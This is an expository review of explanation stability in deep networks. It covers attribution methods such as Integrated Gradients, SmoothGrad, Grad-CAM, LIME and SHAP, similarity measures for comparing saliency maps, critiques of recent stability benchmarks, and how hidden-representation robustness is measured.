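# Explanation stability in deep networks and its link to robust internal representations

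## What does it mean for a network's explanation to be stable?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction through many layers of simple arithmetic. It uses millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular photograph came out as "bull mastiff". Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain individual predictions. Many of these methods produce an attribution, which scores how much each input feature (for an image, each pixel) contributed to the prediction. An attribution for an image is itself a picture, often called a saliency map. Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when someone perturbs the input slightly, for instance by adding faint noise to the photograph.

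Unstable explanations can do practical harm. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a network that classifies a pathology image as malignant, with a map highlighting the part of the tissue where a doctor might then take a biopsy. If a visually identical image gets the same diagnosis but its map highlights a different part, the doctor has little reason to trust either map.

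A network with unstable explanation maps might also have unstable hidden-layer activations, but it is not obvious that the two kinds of stability occur together.

### From an image to an attribution map

A network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer computes weighted sums of these numbers, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies a nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, keep a spatial layout through most of their layers. Each of these layers produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some pattern occurs.

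An input's hidden representation, or embedding, at a given layer is the vector of activations that the layer produces for it. The final layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. An attribution method divides the credit for the score $S_c(x)$ of a class $c$ on an image $x$ among the parts of the image, and there are many ways to do this.

The plain gradient is the simplest explanation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier with score $w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of $S_c$, the score for class $c$, with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all.

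Gradient times input multiplies the derivative for each pixel by that pixel's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pixel with value zero therefore always scores zero. If zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

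Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a neutral baseline input $x'$, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

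$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the correct value. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline.

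SmoothGrad, a method from Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a saliency map for each copy and averages the maps. They found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than about 50 copies brought little visible improvement.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a hidden layer, typically the last convolutional one. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over all positions in that map, which gives one weight per map. It then takes the weighted sum of the maps and discards negative values. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for some of the networks in the paper, which one can enlarge to cover the image.

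LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no gradients. *GLIME* (2023) describes how it works on images. An algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes random variants of the image with some patches removed, records the network's score for each variant, and fits a linear model to the scores, weighting the samples. The linear model's coefficient for each patch is that patch's attribution.

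SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the features as players in a team and gives each one its average contribution to the prediction over the different coalitions it could join. Exact calculation is infeasible for images. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in 10,000 factorial orders. In practice people use approximations, several of which appear in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). KernelSHAP, for instance, estimates the values by weighted linear regression.

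These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two of them on a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley calculation gives each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Any statement about the stability of a network's explanations therefore has to name the method that produced them.

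### The same prediction with a different map

Smilkov and colleagues took an image and a noisy copy that looked the same to a person, and tracked the derivatives with respect to a single pixel along the line between the two. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives fluctuated sharply. The researchers remark that ordinary training gives no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly.

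Ghorbani and colleagues deliberately attacked such maps in a paper that appeared in 2017 and at the AAAI conference in 2019. They used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, all of which SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. For each photograph, an algorithm adjusted the pixels over 300 steps, each time in a direction that increased the difference between the new map and the original. It could change no pixel value by more than a small fixed amount, and the predicted class had to stay the same. One version aimed to move the highlighted area to a region chosen beforehand. In a picture of a trailer truck, it moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were all vulnerable, though Integrated Gradients was the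 hardest to attack.

Random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 8 units also changed the maps. For all three methods, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. But according to the paper's appendix, the noise only disturbed local pockets and did not substantially change the maps' overall shape. A thousand pixels is about 2% of a 224-by-224 image, so many of the top pixels can change while the map as a whole stays recognisable.

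*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) reports a similar case on a larger network. The network classified a photograph and a perturbed version of it as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two plain-gradient maps were strikingly different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst perturbation and tested only a few images of this size, so the case shows that such differences can occur but not how often they do.

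### Should similar inputs have similar explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded from such cases that, in general, similar inputs should have similar explanations. They argue that an explanation that is valid around a point, and not only at the point itself, should stay roughly constant nearby. They also argue that anyone using an explanation to predict what the network will do with slightly different inputs needs it to hold for those inputs too. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) adds that people expect the important factors to be similar for nearby data points.

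Networks do not always treat similar inputs similarly. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates this with a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a series of threshold tests. Two inputs differ in only one feature, which is 2.99 in the first and 3.01 in the second. The tree's first test sends them down different branches, where the tree may use totally different features. Correct explanations of the two predictions should then differ, however close the inputs are.

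Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) raise the same objection for neural networks in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane and then perturbed some of the points. All the perturbed points kept their predicted class, but some had embeddings far from the original point's and close to those of the other class. They argue that the explanation *should* change if the network reaches the same prediction through a different internal computation.

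Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola anticipated this difficulty when they asked whether an explanation has to be robust if the network is not. Their answer depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer debugging a network wants an exact trace from output to input, including any erratic reliance on background noise. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data is better served by an explanation that covers only the aspects the network uses consistently. *ExSum* also acknowledges that slowly varying explanations are easier to learn from, since erratic behaviour hides any general pattern.

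The objection succeeds against using stability to test the explanation method alone, because a method that produced stable maps for an unstable network would obscure the network's instability. Stability is still informative about the network and the method together, since an unstable map is a reason not to generalise from it, whether the network or the method causes the instability.

### Stability, faithfulness and two kinds of robustness

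Explanation stability is easy to confuse with three other properties. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the network used. Prediction robustness is how little the output changes under perturbation. Representation robustness is how little a hidden representation changes, at a stated layer and under a stated measure, such as the distance or angle between the embeddings before and after perturbation.

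A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable and completely unfaithful. A faithful method can also be unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues insist that the gradient map is correct both before and after their attack, because it measures the network's sensitivity at a particular input and the attack changes that input. They attribute the fragility to the network. Faithfulness is much harder to check than stability because there is no known true explanation to compare against. Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to separate the network's errors from those of the attribution method, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise in gradient maps encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

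Robust predictions do not guarantee stable explanations. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the explanation map fastest and the direction that changes the prediction score fastest, and concluded that the two can be perpendicular. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that low levels of noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only mildly but significantly reduced the correlation between the maps. This comparison makes the predictions look somewhat more stable than they are, because accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes, while the correlation is sensitive to small changes in the map.

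Agarwal and colleagues' example of points in the plane shows that an embedding can move a long way while the predicted class stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) show in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that a map can change even when the hidden activations do not. They built two networks for recognising handwritten digits. The second received each image with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its first-layer biases cancelled the subtraction exactly, so the two networks had identical hidden activations and predictions. Their plain-gradient maps were also identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed because that method multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. The experiment does not show instability under a small perturbation, since it compares two networks on recoded images and the shift is large.

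### The hypothesis and its two readings

This report examines the hypothesis that stable explanations accompany robust hidden representations. This hypothesis can be read in two ways, and evidence for one reading is not evidence for the other.

Across networks, the hypothesis predicts that trained networks whose embeddings change less on average under small perturbations will also have explanations that change less on average. This would be useful to know when choosing between networks. Even if the prediction holds, stable embeddings may not be the cause, since networks that differ in representation robustness usually also differ in training, size or accuracy, and any of these might make the explanations more stable.

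When stability is compared across inputs, the network stays fixed and the images vary. The prediction is then that images whose embeddings barely move under perturbation also have maps that barely move. If so, a shift in the embedding could be used as a warning that a particular map is unreliable. Perturbation size can confound this comparison, because more noise tends to move both the embedding and the map, so the two shifts can rise together even if nothing else links them.

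One reading can hold while the other fails. Suppose a training procedure makes both the embeddings and the maps more stable. Networks trained with it will score well on both averages, and a plot of many networks will show a clear trend. But within each network, the images whose embeddings shift most may not be the ones whose maps change most.

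## How is explanation stability measured?

Testing the hypothesis on either reading requires a number for how much an explanation changes. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Perturb an input slightly, usually many times over.
2. Discard every perturbed copy for which the network predicts a different class.
3. Compute the explanations of the original and of each remaining copy, using the same method and settings.
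4. Compare each copy's explanation with the original's, using a measure of similarity or distance.
5. Combine the results over the copies of one input and then over many inputs, by averaging or by taking the worst case.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) applies this procedure to models that detect attacks on networks of connected devices. It starts from 100 traffic records, half of them attacks, and makes ten perturbed copies of each by changing nine traffic statistics. The scale of the change is 1% of a statistic's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. The comparison uses four measures and includes at most five copies per record and model.

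Some explanation methods also need a baseline. LIME draws new random variants of the input at every run, so its attributions vary even if the input stays the same. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) studies this variation on its own, by checking how far the scores of different features overlap across repeated runs. A test with perturbed inputs has to allow for it, or it will blame the perturbation for changes that would have happened anyway. (Retraining the network can change explanations too, but that is a separate question for a later section.)

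### Choosing the perturbations

Some researchers use random noise to test how explanations behave under ordinary disturbance. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), for instance, bases its stability score on the average change in the explanation under small Gaussian noise. Other researchers, such as Ghorbani and colleagues, search for the perturbation of a given size that changes the explanation most.

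*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a recent version of this search, which begins from several starting points, penalises changes of class along the way and checks at the end that the prediction is unchanged. The search takes a lot of computation because the map consists of gradients, so measuring how it changes requires second derivatives. The search can also miss the worst perturbation, in which case the score overstates the explanation's stability.

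Random noise can produce inputs unlike anything in the data. Ilaria Vascotto and colleagues address this problem in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, a paper in the conference volume *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2025). They start from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all possible inputs, and aim for perturbations that stay in that region.

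Vascotto and colleagues' method for tabular data groups the validation data into clusters of about ten points and represents each cluster by its most central member, the medoid. It perturbs a point by picking a medoid near the point's own cluster and moving the numerical features part of the way towards it. Each categorical feature takes the medoid's value with a fixed probability. The algorithm makes at least 100 perturbed copies, drops those whose predicted class changed, and averages the rank correlation between the explanations. Vascotto and colleagues compare this method with random noise on a set of points shaped like a rolled-up sheet. Even faint noise pushed copies off the sheet, while much larger steps towards neighbouring medoids kept them on it.

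It makes sense to test explanations on the kind of input the network will actually receive. But Vascotto and colleagues require a good stability estimator to give higher scores near the data, so finding higher scores there is not independent evidence that explanations are more stable there. They also tune both kinds of perturbation so that, on average, at least 95% of the perturbed copies keep their class, which restricts the test to gentle changes.

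### Keeping only unchanged predictions

An attribution explains the score of one particular class. If a perturbation turns "cat" into "dog", the two maps explain different things and ought to differ. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, criticise existing benchmarks for not enforcing this distinction. They apply prediction-invariance filtering, which means comparing explanations only where the perturbation left the predicted class unchanged. For a classifier $f$, a perturbation $\tau$ and a set of images $D$, the pairs that remain are

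$$D_\tau = \{(x, \tau(x)) : \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(\tau(x)),\ x \in D\}$$

and the retention rate is $|D_\tau|/|D|$, the share of pairs that pass.

The filter checks only whether the top class stays the same, so a pair passes even if the network's confidence in "cat" falls from 95% to 40%, with "cat" still on top. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* therefore also requires similar confidence before and after. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar do not require this, and they leave open how much it would change the scores.

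Filtering also changes which images are included in the stability score. Images that keep their class under a strong perturbation are probably easy for the network to classify, and they may differ between networks. If filtering keeps 70% of one network's pairs and 30% of another's, their average stability scores describe different sets of images. A comparison across networks should therefore use the images retained for all of them, or at least report the retention rates.

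### Measures of similarity

Let $E(x)$ be the explanation of an input $x$. The local Lipschitz ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, over all perturbations $\delta$ up to a size $\epsilon$:

$$L(x) = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

A low ratio means a stable explanation. Other ratios, covered in a later section, divide by the change in a hidden layer. Max-sensitivity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts among the standard measures, is the largest change in the explanation, without the division. Both the ratio and max-sensitivity depend on the scale of the attributions, so a method that doubled all its scores would look twice as unstable even though its maps would look the same.

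Cosine similarity avoids this problem. For the original attribution $a$ and the new one $b$, it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two explanation vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, so it reflects changes in relative importance but not in overall strength.

Cosine similarity measures explanation stability only if it compares the explanation for an input with the explanation for a perturbed copy of that input. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "Explanation Stability Score" as the average cosine similarity between SHAP attributions for *different* inputs with the same label. For BERT, a language model trained here to classify sentences as positive or negative, the score was 0.110 on the original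 test sentences and 0.095 after synonyms replaced some of the words. These low scores do not show that the explanations are unstable, since two sentences can be positive because of different words.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the scores and looks only at their order. If $R_i$ and $\tilde R_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ before and after the perturbation, and there are $d$ features without ties, then

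$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - \tilde R_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order, with 0 for no association. One form, Kendall's $\tau$, is the number of feature pairs that kept their order minus the number that reversed it, divided by the number of all pairs. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by the absolute size of their attributions. Under this ranking, a feature that switches from strong support for a class to equally strong evidence against it keeps its rank, so the correlation does not reflect the switch. The cosine similarity of the signed attributions would change.

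Often only the most important features matter to the user. The top-$k$ Jaccard overlap takes the sets $A_k$ and $B_k$ of the $k$ highest-scoring features before and after, and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

None of these measures uses the positions of the pixels. If someone shuffled the pixels of both maps in the same way, every score would stay the same. The structural similarity index (SSIM) does take position into account. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the local means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

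$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Averaging over all windows gives one score, which is 1 for identical maps.

### One change, several results

Suppose a network has four input features, with attributions of (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) before a perturbation and (0.30, 0.50, 0.05, 0.15) after it. The two strongest features have swapped ranks, and so have the two weakest.

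| Measure | Result | Value for identical explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 Jaccard overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.86 | 1 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.60 | 1 |
| SSIM (all four values in one window) | 0.57 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.33 | 1 |
| Top-1 Jaccard overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.32 | 0 |

The cosine is 0.315/0.365, because the dot product is 0.315 and both vectors have a squared length of 0.365. Every feature moved by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 − 24/60. The Euclidean distance of 0.32 means little without the size of the perturbation. The ratio of the two changes is 3.2 if the input moved by 0.1, but 0.32 if it moved by 1.

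This explanation is stable for a user who wants to know the two most important features, but not for one who wants to know the single most important one, because the top two features swapped places.

Measures disagree on real maps too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, notes that no measure has become standard and reports several. One test applied JPEG compression to photographs of skin lesions and compared the maps for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) was more stable than SmoothGrad by SSIM (0.78 against 0.61), but much less stable by Euclidean distance (25.9 against 9.6). This is probably because Grad-CAM++ highlights broad areas. When a broad area brightens or fades a little, many pixels add to the distance, but the pattern stays recognisable.

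### When highlighted pixels move slightly

Top-$k$ overlap is an especially strict measure for images. If every highlighted pixel moves one place to the right, the map looks the same to a person, but the overlap can drop sharply. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) use the top-$k$ intersection, which is the number of shared pixels divided by $k$. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, they argue that this measure makes attributions seem more fragile than they are, and that it can make random noise look as damaging as a deliberate attack.

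LENS, an alternative to top-$k$ intersection, counts a top pixel in one map as a match if a top pixel of the other map lies within $w$ rows and columns of it. For one photograph of a flower, the maps before and after an attack shared only 14% of their top 1,000 pixels. With $w = 2$, 62% of the original top pixels had a new top pixel nearby, and 40% of the new ones had an original nearby. For Integrated Gradients with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, random perturbations gave an average intersection of 0.26 and a LENS score of 0.71 with $w = 3$.

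The criticism of top-$k$ overlap is convincing, but the higher scores are hard to interpret. A wider window can only raise the score, and the windows around 1,000 separate pixels can together cover much of an image. Two sets of 1,000 pixels chosen independently at random from a 224-by-224 image would score about 0.62 with $w = 3$, compared with 0.02 for the plain intersection. Real top pixels tend to cluster, which lowers the score expected by chance, but without knowing that score we cannot tell how much of the 0.71 reflects real agreement.

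Kamath and colleagues also asked people to judge pairs of maps, and report that about 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-$k$ intersection. They counted an answer for LENS if the person found the maps the same, found them different but could relate both to the image, or preferred the map of the perturbed image. They counted an answer for top-$k$ only if the person preferred the map of the original image. The survey therefore supports LENS less strongly than the percentages suggest.

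The criticism also applies to Ghorbani and colleagues' result for random noise, which relied on the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Among these studies, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (April 2026) ran the most extensive test with prediction filtering. They compared Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), Grad-CAM and LIME. They tested these methods on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and MS COCO (everyday scenes with several objects).

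The perturbations were a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, Gaussian noise and strong JPEG compression. For each retained pair, the suite averages SSIM, the top-100 Jaccard overlap and Spearman's $\rho$, after rescaling $\rho$ to run from 0 to 1. In the four-feature example above, this average would be 0.79 with a top-2 overlap and 0.46 with a top-1 overlap.

The paper's main finding is that without the filter, up to 99% of the pairs would compare explanations of different predictions. On ImageNet, 36% to 68% of pairs kept their class under rotation, depending on the network, and 70% to 73% did under noise. Fewer than 0.1% kept their class under the shift, the brightening or the compression.

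These last figures look suspicious. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that shifting an image confuses the network by leaving a black strip at the border, but rotation leaves black corners, and many predictions stayed the same after it. Repetto and colleagues found that compression lowered the accuracy of four convolutional networks on skin images from 0.91–0.93 to 0.73–0.83, so at least 64% of the images were classified correctly both before and after compression. Their task has only seven classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, and the compression may have been milder, but the gap is still very large. An error in the suite's image processing could also produce retention rates this low.

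The setup for two of the datasets is also unusual. The networks classified CIFAR-10 images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for COCO they received a new final layer with 80 outputs. Since the paper says that it did no fine-tuning on these datasets, that layer was apparently untrained. ImageNet is therefore the most informative of the three, and the paper gives these averages for it:

| Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Spearman, original scale | Top-100 Jaccard | Composite |
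|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The rescaled correlations are easy to misread because 0.5 means a random order. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.603 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.21, although the paper describes the order of importance as preserved. Its Jaccard overlap of 0.060 means that about 11 of the top 100 values remained in the top 100, compared with about 48 for Grad-CAM.

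Grad-CAM has a built-in advantage when stability is measured by the order of pixels. On most of these networks it produces a 7 by 7 grid, which the suite enlarges to 224 by 224 pixels, and the resulting map is so smooth that small disturbances barely change that order. The top 100 pixels can be less stable, because they can all lie within one grid cell, where a slight shift of the peak replaces many of them.

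Several averages in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* do not match its detailed results. The paper gives the average retention under rotation as 30.9%, but the rates in its supplement average about 49%. Grad-CAM's composite score on ImageNet is 0.722 in the main table, but the supplement's figures give at least 0.79 for each of the four networks. The paper also reports that every condition retained at least 553 pairs, although a retention rate of 0.1% would leave only 40 of its 40,000 ImageNet images. The exact values are therefore unreliable. Grad-CAM's ranking is more reliable, because Grad-CAM has the highest score in the supplement for every network and dataset under both rotation and noise, where enough pairs were retained.

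The paper's conclusion that rotation consistently disturbs explanations more than noise does is less well supported. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, three of the four networks scored lower under noise than under rotation. The suite also compares maps pixel by pixel without rotating them back, so even a map that rotated exactly with the object would score lower.

The paper also concludes that stability depends mainly on the explanation method, not on the network's representations, because scores differed by 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients but by at most 0.09 between networks for the same method. However, under noise on ImageNet, where at least 70% of pairs kept their class on every network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.768 on the vision transformer and between 0.613 and 0.642 on the convolutional networks. Grad-CAM scored only 0.054 higher than Integrated Gradients on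 the transformer, so architecture mattered more than method in this comparison. The study also did not measure any hidden representations.

### Stable maps that explain little

A method that highlighted the centre of every image, whatever the image showed, would get a perfect score on every measure in this section. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, propose a score that penalises such methods. For one input, they build a matrix with one column per output of the network. Each column holds the attribution for that output, scaled to add up to 1. The matrix has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_K$, which measure how strongly it amplifies vectors in different directions. The score is

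$$\mathrm{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2}$$

A small $\sigma_1$ limits how large the explanation can get, which Maess and colleagues take as a sign of stability. Large singular values overall let the method give different maps for different classes, which they call sensitivity. If a method spreads credit evenly over all pixels for every class, all columns are identical and only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The score is then 1, the lowest possible, however small $\sigma_1$ is. The highest possible score is $\sqrt{K}$, when all singular values are equal. Maess and colleagues suggest that tuning, for instance of the noise level in SmoothGrad, can achieve enough of both stability and sensitivity. Their notion of stability does not involve perturbed inputs, so the score complements the measures above but cannot replace them.

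*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (Bhavikatti and Stamp, August 2026) reports a conflict between stability and faithfulness in practice. Bhavikatti and Stamp turned the bytes of malicious programs into images in eight ways. For each encoding, they trained a small convolutional network to recognise 17 malware families and explained the network with Grad-CAM.

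To measure faithfulness, they recorded the network's confidence as they hid the highest-scoring pixels step by step, and again as they revealed the same pixels on a blank image. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two confidence curves. To measure stability, they added faint noise to 50 images per encoding and computed the rank correlation between the maps from before and after the noise was added.

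An encoding that plots byte-pair frequencies in a circular layout had the most faithful maps, at 0.229, but came seventh for stability, with a rank correlation of 0.687. Plain grayscale images came second for stability, at 0.934, and seventh for faithfulness, at 0.056. Bhavikatti and Stamp call the two rankings "nearly the inverse" of each other and describe a fundamental tension.

Their own figures show a weaker pattern. An encoding that colours each byte by its type was the most stable and the third most faithful, while a spiral layout was the least stable and ranked sixth for faithfulness. The rank correlation between stability and faithfulness is about −0.33, and with only eight encodings it would have to reach about −0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Each encoding also had its own network, with accuracies from 43% to 69%. The maps explained the true family even when the network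 had predicted another, and the study did not filter out noisy copies that changed the prediction. The study gives examples of faithful maps that are unstable, but it does not establish a general trade-off.

Theoretical results also suggest that stability and faithfulness do not strictly trade off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes infidelity, a measure Yeh and colleagues introduced together with max-sensitivity. An attribution implies how much the network's output should change under a given perturbation, and infidelity is the average squared difference between this implied change and the actual one. Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing an attribution lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not increase its infidelity. In their experiments, smoothing often improved both. Smoothing can therefore make a map more stable without making it less faithful,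 but faithfulness must be measured separately to confirm this.

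## How is the robustness of a hidden representation measured?

The other half of the hypothesis concerns hidden layers. Measuring a hidden layer's robustness also means comparing an input with a perturbed copy, but using the embeddings of the two inputs at that layer. Let $z = h(x)$ be the embedding of the original input and $z' = h(x+\delta)$ the embedding of the perturbed one.

### Angle and distance

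Cosine similarity, which the previous section applied to explanations, also works for embeddings. Embedding shift is the distance between the two vectors, either as it stands or as a fraction of the original embedding's length:

$$\text{absolute shift} = \|z' - z\|, \qquad \text{relative shift} = \frac{\|z' - z\|}{\|z\|}$$

Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so it stays at 1 if a perturbation doubles every activation. The relative shift is also 1 in this case, which means the embedding has moved by a distance equal to its original length.

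Absolute shift depends on scale, as distances between explanations do. Doubling all activations in a layer and halving the weights applied to them doubles the absolute shift without changing the network's outputs. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, measured how far BERT's sentence embeddings move when synonyms replace some of the words. For BERT after ordinary fine-tuning, the paper reports this distance as 4.38 in one place and 0.0375 in another, although it defines the distance the same way in both. One of the calculations probably used rescaled embeddings. Both numbers are hard to interpret without the lengths of the embeddings.

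If $z$ and $z'$ have the same length, the cosine determines the relative shift:

$$\frac{\|z'-z\|}{\|z\|} = \sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(z,z'))}$$

A cosine of 0.99 then corresponds to a relative shift of 14%, and a cosine of 0.90 to a shift of 45%. It is therefore easy to overestimate robustness when the cosine is close to 1.

### Small noise and the Jacobian

For small random noise, the average shift depends on the network's derivatives. Near a given input, a linear function approximates the network up to the chosen layer, so

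$$h(x+\delta) - h(x) \approx J(x)\,\delta$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian. Its entry $J_{ki}$ is the derivative of activation $k$ with respect to input feature $i$. The squared length of the shift is then

$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \sum_k \Big(\sum_i J_{ki}\delta_i\Big)^2 = \sum_k\sum_i\sum_j J_{ki}J_{kj}\,\delta_i\delta_j$$

Suppose the noise in each feature is independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $\delta_i\delta_j$ is zero when $i$ and $j$ differ and $\sigma^2$ when they are the same, so only the squared entries of the Jacobian remain. Averaging over inputs as well gives

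$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|^2 \approx \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

Here $\|J\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. The error in the approximation involves higher powers of $\sigma$. Rajput calls the left-hand side "embedding drift".

The Frobenius norm describes the average effect of random noise on the embedding and does not show how large the worst case can be. For example, if a network's embedding has two activations, one equal to three times the first input and the other equal to the second input, its squared Frobenius norm is 9 + 1 = 10. A step of length 0.1 moves the embedding by 0.3 if it changes only the first input, but by 0.1 if it changes only the second. A network that multiplies each input by $\sqrt 5$ has the same Frobenius norm, but every step of length 0.1 moves its embedding by about 0.22.

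Computing the Jacobian of a large network takes a lot of computation, so Rajput estimates its norm from 50 small steps away from the input. He divides the squared shift in the representation at each step by the square of the step size, 0.01, and averages the results. This works if the steps are Gaussian random vectors multiplied by 0.01. If each step has a length of exactly 0.01, the average must be multiplied by the number of input features, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

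It is harder to say how small the noise must be. A ReLU network is exactly linear until the perturbation switches some unit on or off, and noise that looks faint can switch many units. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves a 224-by-224 colour image a Euclidean distance of about 3.9, because it changes 150,528 values.

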